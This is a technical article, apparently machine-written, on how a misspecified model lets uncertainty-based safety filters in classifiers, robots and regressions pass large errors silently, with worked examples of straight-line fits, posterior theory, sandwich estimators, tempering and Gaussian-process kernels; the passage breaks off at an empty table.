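# How a wrong model makes uncertainty-based safety filters fail without warning

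## What an uncertainty-based safety filter assumes

A safety filter is a rule that lets a machine's proposed action or answer through only if it passes a test. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in motor racing, describes the filter as a supervisor that monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent a catastrophe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces the unsafe ones.

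An uncertainty-based filter uses the model's own uncertainty to decide whether to allow an action or answer. The model predicts what an action will do, or what the right answer is, and gives the prediction an uncertainty score that should be high when the prediction is unreliable. If the score is high, the filter blocks the action, refuses to answer (abstention), or hands over to a person or a fallback system (deferral). This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the dangerous situations beforehand. However, the score comes from the same model whose predictions it should check, so one wrong assumption can make both the prediction and the score unreliable.

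### The rule and its four outcomes

The filter gives each situation x an uncertainty score u(x). It acts if u(x) ≤ t, where t is a threshold; otherwise it blocks, abstains or defers.

Image classifiers use the same rule, but with a threshold on confidence instead of uncertainty. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts a label and one that returns a confidence score. The system outputs the label if the confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains. A common confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability a network assigns to its top class. According to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), deployed vision models accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors pass without warning.

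Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter for a robot arm that works from camera images. The filter uses a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Several other networks predict the same step, and their disagreement is the uncertainty score. The filter classifies any step that scores above a threshold as a potential failure, and a fallback policy steers the robot away before it gets there. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar rule while training a filter, treating simulated steps as trustworthy as long as their ensemble-based uncertainty stays below a threshold.

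Whatever the application, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| Low score: the filter lets it through | Correct acceptance | Silent failure |
| High score: the filter stops it | False alarm | Caught failure |

A silent failure is an error larger than the application tolerates, with an uncertainty score too low to trigger the filter. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) use the term this way in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, for a wrong diagnosis with a high confidence score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) treats preventing silent failures as the common goal of several research areas that developed separately, including selective classification and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. False alarms annoy people and get noticed, but nothing marks a silent failure when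 the decision is made. A filter that misses every error therefore produces the same log as a filter on a model that makes none.

A calibrated classifier can still make confident errors. Calibration means that, among the cases to which the classifier gives 90% confidence, 90% turn out right. The other 10% are wrong, and a filter that accepts predictions with at least 90% confidence will accept all of these errors. Bungert and colleagues therefore treat calibration and preventing silent failures as separate tasks.

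### What the score measures

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, as in a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether it means "head" or "tail" as they are about the result of a coin toss, but they could remove their uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary.

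An old identity in statistics shows how the two kinds enter a prediction error. Let Y be the outcome at x, f(x) its true average, and ŷ the prediction of a model fitted to a random set of training data. Then, as Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) derive in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*,

E[(Y − ŷ)²] = Var(Y) + (E[ŷ] − f(x))² + Var(ŷ),

or in words: expected squared error = noise variance + squared bias + variance of the fit. To get there, add and subtract f(x) inside the square on the left. The new outcome's noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the training data, so the cross term vanishes, leaving the noise variance plus the expected squared distance between ŷ and f(x). Adding and subtracting E[ŷ], the average prediction over all possible training sets, splits that distance into bias and variance in the same way. The noise variance is aleatoric. Bias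 and variance of the fit are both epistemic, since both reflect ignorance of the truth.

Most epistemic scores estimate only the variance of the fit. A Bayesian method measures how far predictions differ across the parameter values that remain plausible after the data, and an ensemble measures how far its networks' predictions differ. Both compare candidate fits with one another, never with the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extend the identity to a broad family of loss functions and argue that common epistemic scores omit the bias. They add that these scores capture only part of the variance, because networks trained on the same data can't show how the fit would change with a different training set.

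Suppose the noise variance is 1, the bias is 3 and the variance of the fit is 0.04. The expected squared error is then 1 + 3² + 0.04 = 10.04, but the epistemic score is only 0.04. In a simple regression, ten times as much data cuts the score to roughly 0.004 while the bias stays at 3, so the filter becomes more permissive even though the prediction hardly improves.

A model that also learns its noise level from the data absorbs the bias into that estimate, as Jiménez and colleagues point out. In the example, it would estimate a noise variance near 10 instead of 1. A filter on total variance might therefore stop a prediction that a purely epistemic filter passes. Seo and colleagues deliberately remove the aleatoric part of the uncertainty because a filter that reacts to ordinary randomness can become too cautious to use, but this also removes the one number in which the bias might have shown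 up.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) partly disputes the pessimistic reading. It proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, a stronger property than ordinary calibration, its spread cannot encode bias. It concludes that users can trust such a model locally, even if they cannot estimate its epistemic uncertainty globally. This seems right, but someone has to establish the calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes, and a filter matters most where outcomes are scarce.

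### How a model can be wrong

*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters can produce the true distribution. For filters, a slightly wider definition is more convenient, which also covers conflicts with built-in assumptions, such as a prior or the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Misspecification in this wider sense has five main forms.

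The function class may be too narrow, in which case all the functions that fit the data can agree on a prediction only because the class excludes others that fit equally well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with two groups of points and a new point to classify. Every straight line that separates the groups puts the new point on the positive side, but some quadratic curves that fit the data equally well put it on the negative side.

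The noise model may be wrong. Kato and colleagues consider measurements whose true noise has heavy tails, so extreme values occur far more often than under a Gaussian distribution. A model that assumes Gaussian noise will never match the true distribution, even with infinite data. A filter that relies on that model's tail probabilities will underestimate the probability of rare, large errors.

The prior or the kernel may be wrong. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. If the kernel only allows the temperature along a pipe to change over several metres, and the sensors are one metre apart, the model will report near certainty everywhere between them, even if there is a hot spot ten centimetres wide between two sensors.

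After training, the inputs may change, or the relation between input and output may change. Bungert and colleagues tested skin-lesion classifiers on lesion subtypes held back from training, and measured the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all levels of strictness. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, this rate was about 0.5% on familiar data and 49% on the new subtypes. The best of the nine scores they compared only reduced it to 45.5%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of the second kind of change, in which someone estimates a coin's bias from many tosses and then another person swaps the coin.

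Finally, an outcome may occur for which the model has no category. In the coin example, this would happen if a new rule made some tosses "invalid" while the model still divided all its probability between heads and tails. Seo and colleagues show something close to this in a simulated car with two hazard zones, one of which the car never enters in the training data. When their world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot. The predicted state looked ordinary, so a score computed from that state alone would have stayed low. This is why their filter scores the state and action together.

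### The split road

*Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lane that splits in two, with training data from drivers who went left and drivers who went right. A network that minimizes mean squared error in effect assumes a Gaussian output of fixed width, which has a single peak. Its best fit is therefore the average of the two steering angles, which sends the car between the lanes.

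Suppose half of the drivers steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right, so the average is 0. From 10,000 examples, the network can estimate that average to within about 0.2 degrees, so an epistemic score is close to zero. When Cervera and colleagues fitted a Bayesian neural network to a one-dimensional version of the problem, its epistemic uncertainty vanished throughout the training range because the network had estimated the average correctly.

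The squared-error identity gives a bias of zero here because the average angle is zero, so the whole error of 400 square degrees counts as noise. But the average is the wrong angle to steer by. The generalized identity of Jiménez and colleagues compares whole distributions, so it counts the gap between a one-peaked and a two-peaked distribution as bias.

Whether the crash comes without warning depends on which uncertainty the filter uses. If the network learns its variance, it still steers at 0 degrees but outputs a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and a filter on total variance would stop the car. Total variance is still not quite the right measure, because both exits are clear and the car only needs a basis for choosing one. Cervera and colleagues recovered both peaks with a more flexible output distribution, built using normalizing flows.

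Making the network larger does not remove all of these problems. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that for very flexible learners the best available hypothesis comes close to the truth, so uncertainty about the model class "essentially disappears", provided the other assumptions hold. Gruber and colleagues reject this as a general rule because it presupposes that the data contain every relevant variable without measurement error. If a variable is missing, the noise estimate averages over its values and can be too low for some of them. Jiménez and colleagues add that regularization, which favors simple solutions and makes learning from finite data possible, produces bias even when the network could represent the truth. A larger network also cannot represent two peaks if its output format allows only one. For filters, the critics have the stronger case because the other assumptions fail in many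 of the situations for which people install a filter.

### Two faults that are not misspecification

Reports of overconfident models often mix misspecification with two other faults, which have different cures.

One cause of a misleadingly low uncertainty score is a poor approximation to the posterior, the distribution over parameter values that Bayesian reasoning yields from the prior and the data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it. Jiménez and colleagues note that popular approximations often capture a single region of plausible parameters and miss the others. The score can then be too low even though the model is correct, and better computation fixes the problem. If the model is misspecified, the exact posterior can itself settle on a wrong answer, and better computation only brings the result closer to that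 wrong answer.

The other is a badly chosen threshold or scaling factor. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that one common family of learned filters switches to the safe controller at a user-defined threshold, with no formal guidance for choosing it. A threshold that is too strict causes many false alarms, while one that is too loose lets unfamiliar situations through. Seo and colleagues set their threshold using held-out data so that a chosen share of familiar transitions passes. The held-out data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not silent failures.

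Sorting past cases by uncertainty score helps to tell whether the fault lies in the threshold or in how the scores order the cases. If the errors cluster at the uncertain end, some threshold would have caught them. If errors and successes are mixed together, no threshold will separate them. Rescaling the scores without changing their order won't help either, because the filter will still accept the same cases for any given share accepted. Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, improved calibration but left the distance to an ideal ordering largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks, which do reorder the cases, reduced that distance most.

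Interleaving alone does not show that the model is wrong, because irreducible noise or a score that discards information can also cause it. Shin and Kim calculate that in one widely used vision network, the maximum softmax probability does not respond to small changes in 767 of 768 feature dimensions. When they combined it with a distance computed from the same network's features, the new score matched or improved the ordering in 382 of 385 test conditions.

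### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can compute the bias directly on real data because, as Gruber and colleagues stress, the true average is unknown. Each kind of evidence gets around this differently. A theorem assumes a particular truth and model, and can prove that a score shrinks to zero while the error does not, but it does not establish how often deployed systems meet its conditions. Simulations and controlled experiments with a known truth can measure noise, bias and variance separately, and Jiménez and colleagues argue that only repeated sampling of this kind can separate the components of the variance. However, the problems studied this way are usually small and artificial.

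Benchmarks use real images or questions with known answers, so researchers can use them to count silent failures reliably. They are much less useful for finding the cause, because a good result may have little to do with the quality of the epistemic score and a bad one may reflect any of the faults above. Accident records show that an error did harm outside the laboratory. But unless investigators also recover the score and the threshold at the time, they cannot tell whether the system failed silently or raised a warning that someone ignored.

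## Theorems on parametric models that are wrong

A parametric model has a fixed number of adjustable values, such as the intercept and slope of a straight line. When no setting of those values matches the truth, the fit usually converges to one particular wrong answer as the amount of data grows, and the reported uncertainty about that answer shrinks to zero.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

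Suppose the true function is y = x² with no noise, and the training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. An analyst fits a line y = a + bx by least squares. With many examples, Bayesian linear regression that assumes Gaussian noise and a vague prior gives almost the same line.

The best line is flat (b = 0) because the parabola is symmetric about zero, which makes x and y uncorrelated. Its height a is the average of x², which is 1/3. Lines fitted to finite samples scatter around this line and approach it as the number of examples n grows. At x = 3 the best line predicts 0.33 and the true value is 9, so the error is 8.67 at any n, apart from the scatter.

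The uncertainty score behaves quite differently. The best line leaves residuals x² − 1/3, with a variance of 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089, and the model treats them as random noise. The textbook formulas then give a variance of 0.089/n for the intercept and 3 × 0.089/n for the slope, since the inputs have variance 1/3. The two estimates are uncorrelated, so the fitted mean at x has

variance = 0.089 × (1 + 3x²) / n.

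At x = 3 the variance is 2.49/n, so the standard deviation is 0.158 at n = 100 and 0.0158 at n = 10,000. A filter that defers when the standard deviation is above 0.05 starts to act at about 1,000 examples, when the error is still 8.67.

A simple check on the input range would stop x = 3, which lies far outside the data, but the line is also wrong within the training range. At x = 1, on the edge of that range, the line is off by 0.67, and the score falls from 0.060 at n = 100 to 0.0060 at n = 10,000. At x = 0, in the middle of the data, the line is off by 0.33 and the score is only 0.030 at n = 100, so the filter already acts.

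Adding the estimated noise to the score helps within the range of the data. The total standard deviation there is about 0.30, and the error at x = 1 is 2.2 times that, which is large but plausible. At x = 3, with 10,000 examples, the total standard deviation is still about 0.30, but the error is 29 times that.

### Where the posterior goes

The same thing happens in most smooth parametric models, for a reason that lies in Bayes's rule itself. Let p₀ be the true density of the data and p_θ the density that the model assigns with parameter θ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

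K(θ) = E₀[log p₀(X) − log p_θ(X)]

measures how far the model with parameter θ is from the truth. E₀ is the average over data from the true process, and K(θ) is zero only if the two densities coincide.

To compare two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂, Bayes's rule multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. With independent observations, the logarithm of that ratio is a sum of n terms whose average is K(θ₂) − K(θ₁). By the law of large numbers,

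log posterior odds ≈ log prior odds + n × [K(θ₂) − K(θ₁)].

Suppose θ₁ is closer to the truth by 0.01. After 1,000 observations the data favor it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and after 10,000 by e¹⁰⁰. The posterior therefore concentrates on the parameter θ* with the smallest divergence. Only differences in K enter the formula, so the best candidate's own divergence from the truth, K(θ*), cancels out, and the posterior can be just as narrow when that candidate is a terrible model as when it is an excellent one.

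The posterior's width depends on the shape of K near its minimum θ*. There K is roughly a parabola with curvature V, K(θ) ≈ K(θ*) + ½V(θ − θ*)². The posterior is then roughly proportional to exp(−½nV(θ − θ̂)²), where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter that gives the observed data the highest probability. This is a normal distribution with variance 1/(nV), so its width shrinks like 1/√n. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the coefficients that minimize the divergence also minimize the expected squared error. In the example, θ* is the flat line.

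Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) turned this kind of sketch into a theorem in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. They assume that the log-likelihood is smooth near θ*, that the prior density is continuous and positive there, and that the posterior contracts around θ* at the rate 1/√n. Then the posterior approaches a normal distribution with center θ̂ and covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is now a matrix of curvatures. The convergence is strong, in that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set goes to zero.

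### Credible sets that are too narrow or too wide

The estimate θ̂ also varies from one dataset to the next, and a trustworthy posterior should be about as wide as that variation. In a wrong model it generally isn't. The covariance of θ̂ is approximately

V⁻¹ D V⁻¹ / n,

where D is the covariance matrix of the gradient of log p_θ(X) at θ*. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. When the model is correct, D equals V, the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹, and a 95% credible set covers the true parameter about 95% of the time. When the model is wrong, D and V can differ by any amount.

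Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the model assumes normal data with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, but the true variance is σ². The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n to each side of the sample mean, whose standard deviation is σ/√n. If σ is 3, the interval covers the true mean about 49% of the time, and if σ is 10, about 16%. If σ is 0.5, coverage is above 99.9%, and a filter using that interval would defer more often than it needs to. More data don't change these percentages, because the interval's width and the sample mean's standard deviation shrink at the same rate.

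In this example the closest parameter is the true mean, so only the width is wrong. This also happens in some serious applications. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) extends the theorem to data that are not identically distributed, partly because of a problem in cosmology. Cosmologists replace complicated models of the early universe with Gaussian ones, and some of the resulting error bars for the universe's expansion rate do not overlap. It is unclear whether this is due to the simplified models or to statistical error. Koers and colleagues prove that if the Gaussian model has the right means and covariances, the closest parameter is the true one, but the credible sets can still be too narrow or too wide.

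The straight line is a worse case, because even its closest parameter gives wrong predictions, and a credible set with perfect coverage would only be covering that parameter.

### Standard errors for a wrong model

Frequentist statistics has had a repair for the width since 1980, when the econometrician Halbert White showed how to estimate the sandwich from data. For least squares with input vectors x_i (each including a 1 for the intercept) and residuals r_i, the estimate is

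(Σ x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ (Σ r_i² x_i x_iᵀ) (Σ x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹.

The usual formula replaces every r_i² with one common noise variance. White's version keeps each r_i² separate, so its variance estimate reflects whether large residuals occur at inputs that strongly affect the fit.

Many users know this estimator as a correction for noise that varies with x. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) stress in *Models as Approximations I* that it is also valid when the true relation is curved, provided that the (x, y) pairs are independent draws from one distribution. Under the same condition, it is also valid to bootstrap by repeatedly drawing n whole pairs with replacement and refitting the line to see how much the fit varies. A bootstrap that reshuffles the residuals around the fitted line is not valid here, because it assumes the line is right.

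The corrections can be large and go in both directions within one regression. Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract features. The sandwich standard error was 0.58 times the usual one for median income and 1.84 times the usual one for the share of industrial buildings. The bootstrap and sandwich standard errors agreed to within about 6%. A filter based on the usual standard errors would have been too strict about the income coefficient and too lax about the industrial buildings coefficient.

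In the straight-line example, the residuals are largest at the ends of the range, where they affect the slope most. The sandwich variance of the slope is 0.419/n, compared with 0.267/n from the usual formula. At x = 3 the variance of the fitted mean is then (0.089 + 9 × 0.419)/n = 3.86/n, and the standard deviation at n = 10,000 is 0.0196. The filter still acts at that sample size, because the sandwich variance only raises the point at which it switches to acting from about 1,000 examples to about 1,540.

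The sandwich estimator measures how far the fitted line may be from the best line, and here the two are close. It ignores bias, which is the gap between the best line and the truth. David Freedman's *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009) makes this objection in general form. If the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and the sandwich estimator adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the estimator may get the variance right, but the parameters it describes are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics.

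*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), which defends the sandwich estimator, accepts that more data does not remove the gap between the best approximation and the truth. It argues that a best approximation can still be useful, for instance for predictions about whole populations as opposed to fixed inputs. This is a reasonable defense of regression in social science, where a researcher may want only the average trend. It doesn't help a filter much, since a filter has to decide about one input at a time.

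The best approximation also depends on where the inputs fall, as Buja and colleagues point out. With inputs uniform on [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1], the best line for the same parabola is y = x − 1/6, with a slope of 1 instead of 0. Each dataset gives a confident estimate of its own line. At x = 3 the lines predict 2.83 and 0.33, and with enough data a filter would accept both predictions.

Freedman's objection is therefore decisive for the parabola, but it is weaker for the cosmological models of Koers and colleagues, where the closest parameter is the one the researchers want. For a filter, it matters whether the model gets the average outcome right and only the noise wrong. The sandwich cannot determine this, but it can help detect that the model is wrong in some way. Buja and colleagues derive a test for whether the sandwich and the usual standard error differ by more than chance would explain.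 In the straight-line example, the two slope variances differ by a factor of 1.57, so with enough data the test would show that the model is wrong. But variable noise around a straight line can also cause such a difference, and the test does not measure the size of the error at x = 3.

Bayesian methods can give widths similar to the sandwich's. Szpiro and colleagues derive the sandwich from a Bayesian model that doesn't assume a straight line. BayesBag computes a posterior for each of many bootstrap datasets and averages the posteriors. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) adapts BayesBag to fast approximate posteriors and reviews the theory. With bootstrap datasets of the original size, the averaged posterior has covariance (V⁻¹ + V⁻¹DV⁻¹)/n, the sum of the Bayesian and the sandwich covariance. In the example with σ = 3, BayesBag raises the coverage of the 95% interval from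 49% to about 96%. For the straight line at x = 3 and n = 10,000, it gives a standard deviation of 0.0252, half the threshold. The variational version also centers on the closest parameter, and its width also shrinks like 1/√n.

### When the posterior does not settle

In the results so far, the posterior at least contracts to the best parameter. Kleijn and van der Vaart have to assume this, and Grünwald and van Ommen show in simulations that it may not happen.

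Their simplest experiment fits polynomials and assumes Gaussian noise with constant variance. Each data point independently has a 50% chance of being exactly (0, 0). Otherwise, x is uniform on [−1, 1] and y is pure noise around zero. The true regression function is y = 0, which is in the simplest model and has substantial prior weight. The only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

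Standard Bayesian inference, choosing among polynomials up to degree 50, overfitted badly on 100 observations when about 50 of them were at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on the right curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed those points, it did well. Their main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of powers of one input, gave essentially the same result. As the sample grew, the posterior moved toward more complex models that predicted poorly.

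This happens because a mixture of wrong models can fit better than any single one. When the curves all pass close to (0, 0) and fan out elsewhere, averaging them gives a prediction that is narrow at zero and wide away from it. That resembles the true noise pattern, which no single model in the set can represent. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression. The mixture beats the best single model on log-loss, the penalty −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability given to the outcome. Bayesian updating favors low log-loss, but the mixture's average curve is a worse prediction than y = 0.

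In this failure, unlike the one in the straight-line example, the posterior stays spread out, so an epistemic score might remain high enough to trigger a filter. Grünwald and van Ommen did not test a filter, but they measured how accurately each method estimated its own squared error. When the model was wrong, standard Bayes estimated this error much less accurately than their alternative did.

Their alternative is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. A smaller η can help if it makes the integral of p₀ × (p_θ/p_θ*)^η at most 1 for every θ. These functions can then be treated as a new model, with any missing probability assigned to an event that never occurs. The new model contains the true distribution p₀, because the ratio is 1 at θ = θ*,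 and its ordinary posterior is exactly the tempered one. Tempering thus turns a misspecified problem into a well-specified one whose true parameter is θ*.

Nobody can check the condition directly, since p₀ is unknown. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm therefore chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it predicts each observation from the earlier ones, using parameters drawn from the tempered posterior, and it picks the η with the lowest total log-loss. In the polynomial experiment it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. Learning η by the usual Bayesian methods didn't work, because they tempered too little.

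Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, examines a related linear model with 40 inputs and 100 observations, and finds that the prior settings pull the posterior away from the best parameter. The prior's contribution to the noise estimate was large compared with the true noise variance of 0.025. Weaker priors, not tied to the noise variance, would remove most of that bias. This is a reason for caution about the size of the effect in small samples, but it doesn't explain why dropping the points at (0, 0) fixed the polynomial fit. Grünwald and van Ommen also report that SafeBayes kept its advantage under several other priors, though they concede that whether real data behave this way needs further study.

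### Tempering as a repair for the width

Other researchers use tempering to correct the width of a posterior that already has the right center. In the example where the true standard deviation is 3 and the model assumes 1, η = 1/9 makes the interval three times as wide and gives exactly 95% coverage. Again, η is hard to find without knowing the true distribution.

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four ways of choosing the learning rate η. In linear regressions whose noise varied with the inputs, all four had about the right coverage when the variation was mild. When it was severe, only one did. That method uses the bootstrap to adjust η until the credible sets reach the desired coverage. The estimated coefficients were about equally accurate under all four, as expected if η affects the posterior's spread but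 hardly moves its center.

The second test was harder and closer to the straight-line example. It used a logistic regression with the wrong curve to estimate how much a patient's diagnostic measure must improve before the patient reports feeling better. With mild misspecification, coverage was reasonable but got worse as the sample grew, because a larger sample narrows the interval around a wrong cutoff and the true cutoff is more likely to fall outside it. All four methods did poorly when the misspecification was stronger.

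Wu and Martin removed the bias by dropping the logistic curve and building a posterior directly from a loss function that counts how often a proposed cutoff misclassifies patients. The true cutoff minimizes the expected loss, so the posterior was now centered correctly, and the bootstrap method achieved 95% coverage at every sample size. SafeBayes still gave intervals that were too narrow. This repair works only for quantities, such as the cutoff, that can be defined without the doubtful model, which usually excludes the outcome of an action that nobody has tried.

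Tempering with any fixed η cannot keep the filter working in the straight-line example as the sample grows. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) proves a Bernstein-von Mises theorem for tempered posteriors in wrong models, assuming that they concentrate on the closest parameter. Tempering multiplies the variance by 1/η, but the variance still shrinks like 1/n. To keep the score at x = 3 above 0.05, η would have to be below about 0.1 at 10,000 examples and below 0.001 at a million, which amounts to using only 1,000 examples regardless of the sample size. Calibrating η to cover the best slope would give about 0.64 at any sample size.

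### Pointwise optimal parameter sets

Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, use the parameter distribution for a different purpose. They study surrogate models, which are fast approximations to slow simulations. Examples include formulas for the forces between atoms, fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations. These calculations are plentiful and almost noise-free, so the ordinary posterior is extremely narrow and nearly all the remaining error comes from the wrong formula.

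Their argument compares two kinds of loss. The first is the average of the log-losses for each parameter value, and the second is the log-loss of the averaged prediction. Jensen's inequality implies that the first is never smaller than the second. With a lot of data, Bayesian inference in effect minimizes the first, which is lowest when all the probability is on the single best parameter. But the second measures how well the distribution as a whole predicts. If the noise has standard deviation ε, a distribution concentrated on one wrong parameter has a predictive loss that grows like 1/ε² as ε goes to zero, because it gives almost no probability to the points it misses.

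To avoid this, the distribution must give some probability to parameters that reproduce each training point exactly. Swinburne and Perez call the set of parameters that reproduce a given point a pointwise optimal parameter set, or POPS. When the model is wrong, no single choice of parameters belongs to all of these sets, so the distribution stays wide even with infinite data.

In practice, for each training point, their method finds the parameters with the lowest overall loss among those that fit that point exactly. It then draws a box around all these fits and samples parameters uniformly from it. For the parabola, the best line through the point at x = 1 is y = 0.5 + 0.5x, the best through the point at x = −1 is y = 0.5 − 0.5x, and the best through the point at x = 0 is y = 0. With many examples, the box contains intercepts from 0 to 0.5 and slopes from −0.5 to 0.5. The standard deviation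 of the sampled predictions no longer depends on n, as a comparison at n = 10,000 shows.

| Input | Error of the best line | Usual score | Sandwich | BayesBag | POPS box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.33 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0042 | 0.14 |
| x = 1 | 0.67 | 0.0060 | 0.0071 | 0.0093 | 0.32 |
| x = 3 | 8.67 | 0.0158 | 0.0196 | 0.0252 | 0.88 |

With the POPS score, the filter defers at x = 3 however much data it has. It also defers everywhere else, including at x = 0.58, where the best line is exactly right, because a threshold of 0.05 is sensible only for a score that shrinks as data grows. With a threshold of 0.35, the filter would accept the whole training range, with errors up to 0.67, and defer on inputs beyond about 1.1.

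Within the range of the data, the POPS score is a little under half the error, so it is a usable guide to how wrong the line is. At x = 3 it is only a tenth of the error, and the sampled lines predict values between −1.5 and 2 when the true value is 9. The filter makes the right decision, but the range of predictions is not a reliable bound on the outcome.

Swinburne and Perez tested the method on new cases from the same source as the training data, and it did well. For tungsten, they fitted a model with 1,596 parameters to as many as 129,853 energies and forces. The share of test points outside the predicted range fell from 2% with the least data to 0.2% with the most. In a typical case the predicted average error was 23% above the actual one, so the ranges were not simply very wide. For an alloy of four metals, the method slightly underestimated the largest errors. Fitting takes about twice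 as long as ordinary Bayesian regression. The argument relies on nearly noise-free data, since otherwise the method would treat random noise in each training point as a defect of the model.

It also relies on the model's defect showing up in the training data. Suppose the true function is y = x up to x = 1 and y = x² beyond. If the training data come from [−1, 1], a straight line fits every point perfectly, so all the pointwise fits coincide and the box shrinks to a single line. At x = 3 that line predicts 3, but the true value is 9. Because the residuals are zero, the usual score, the sandwich and the POPS score are also zero. Conformal methods, which set the width from errors on held-out cases, would also give a width of zero if those cases came from [−1, 1].

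## Theorems on Gaussian processes with the wrong kernel

A Gaussian process (GP) avoids part of the straight line's problem, because with most kernels it can fit any continuous curve. Given enough data in a region, its predictions there approach the truth even if the kernel is wrong. The uncertainty score is much more sensitive to the kernel than the predictions are. If the kernel is suited to functions smoother than the true function, the score can be far too low between the data points, and sometimes far outside their range too.

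### Why surprising data cannot raise the score

Suppose each observation y_i is f(x_i) plus noise with variance λ, and the GP has prior mean zero and kernel k. Let K be the matrix of kernel values k(x_i, x_j) between the n training inputs, k_x the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x, and I the identity matrix. The posterior for f(x) is then a normal distribution with

mean(x) = k_xᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

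σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k_x.

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the amount that the observations remove. Karvonen and Oates (2026) point out in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* that the observed values y appear only in the formula for the mean. With the kernel fixed, σ therefore depends on the measurement locations, not the measured values. A surprising measurement changes the prediction but never raises σ, and usually lowers it.

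The squared exponential kernel is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two inputs and the length scale ℓ sets how far correlation reaches. With ℓ = 1 and noise-free readings at 0 and 0.2, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of about 0.2 under the model, so readings of 1 and −1 would be a ten-standard-deviation event. Yet the score midway between the two inputs is 0.007, the same as for readings of 1 and 1.02. If the true length scale is 0.2, readings of 1 and −1 are a 2.3-standard-deviation event, and the error at the midpoint given those readings has a standard deviation of 0.17, about 25 times the score.

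### A length scale that is too long

A single observation can produce the failure. Suppose the model has length scale 1, the true function is a draw from a GP with length scale 0.2, both have variance 1, and the only data is a noise-free reading y at x = 0. At x = 0.2 the model's kernel value is e^(−0.02) = 0.980, so it predicts 0.980y with a standard deviation of √(1 − e^(−0.04)) = 0.198.

The true correlation between f(0) and f(0.2) is only e^(−0.5) = 0.607. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, gives the general formula for the error of a GP with the wrong kernel. In this case it reduces to

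error variance = 1 + 0.980² − 2 × 0.980 × 0.607 = 0.772,

so the actual error has a standard deviation of 0.878. The nominal 95% interval, two reported standard deviations to each side, contains the truth about 35% of the time. If the application tolerates errors up to 0.5, the model puts the chance of a larger one at about 1%, and the actual chance is 57%.

The table shows the same calculation for other kernels. Matérn kernels, such as the Matérn-1/2 kernel exp(−r/ℓ), allow rougher functions than the squared exponential.

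| Assumed kernel | Reported standard deviation | Actual error | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
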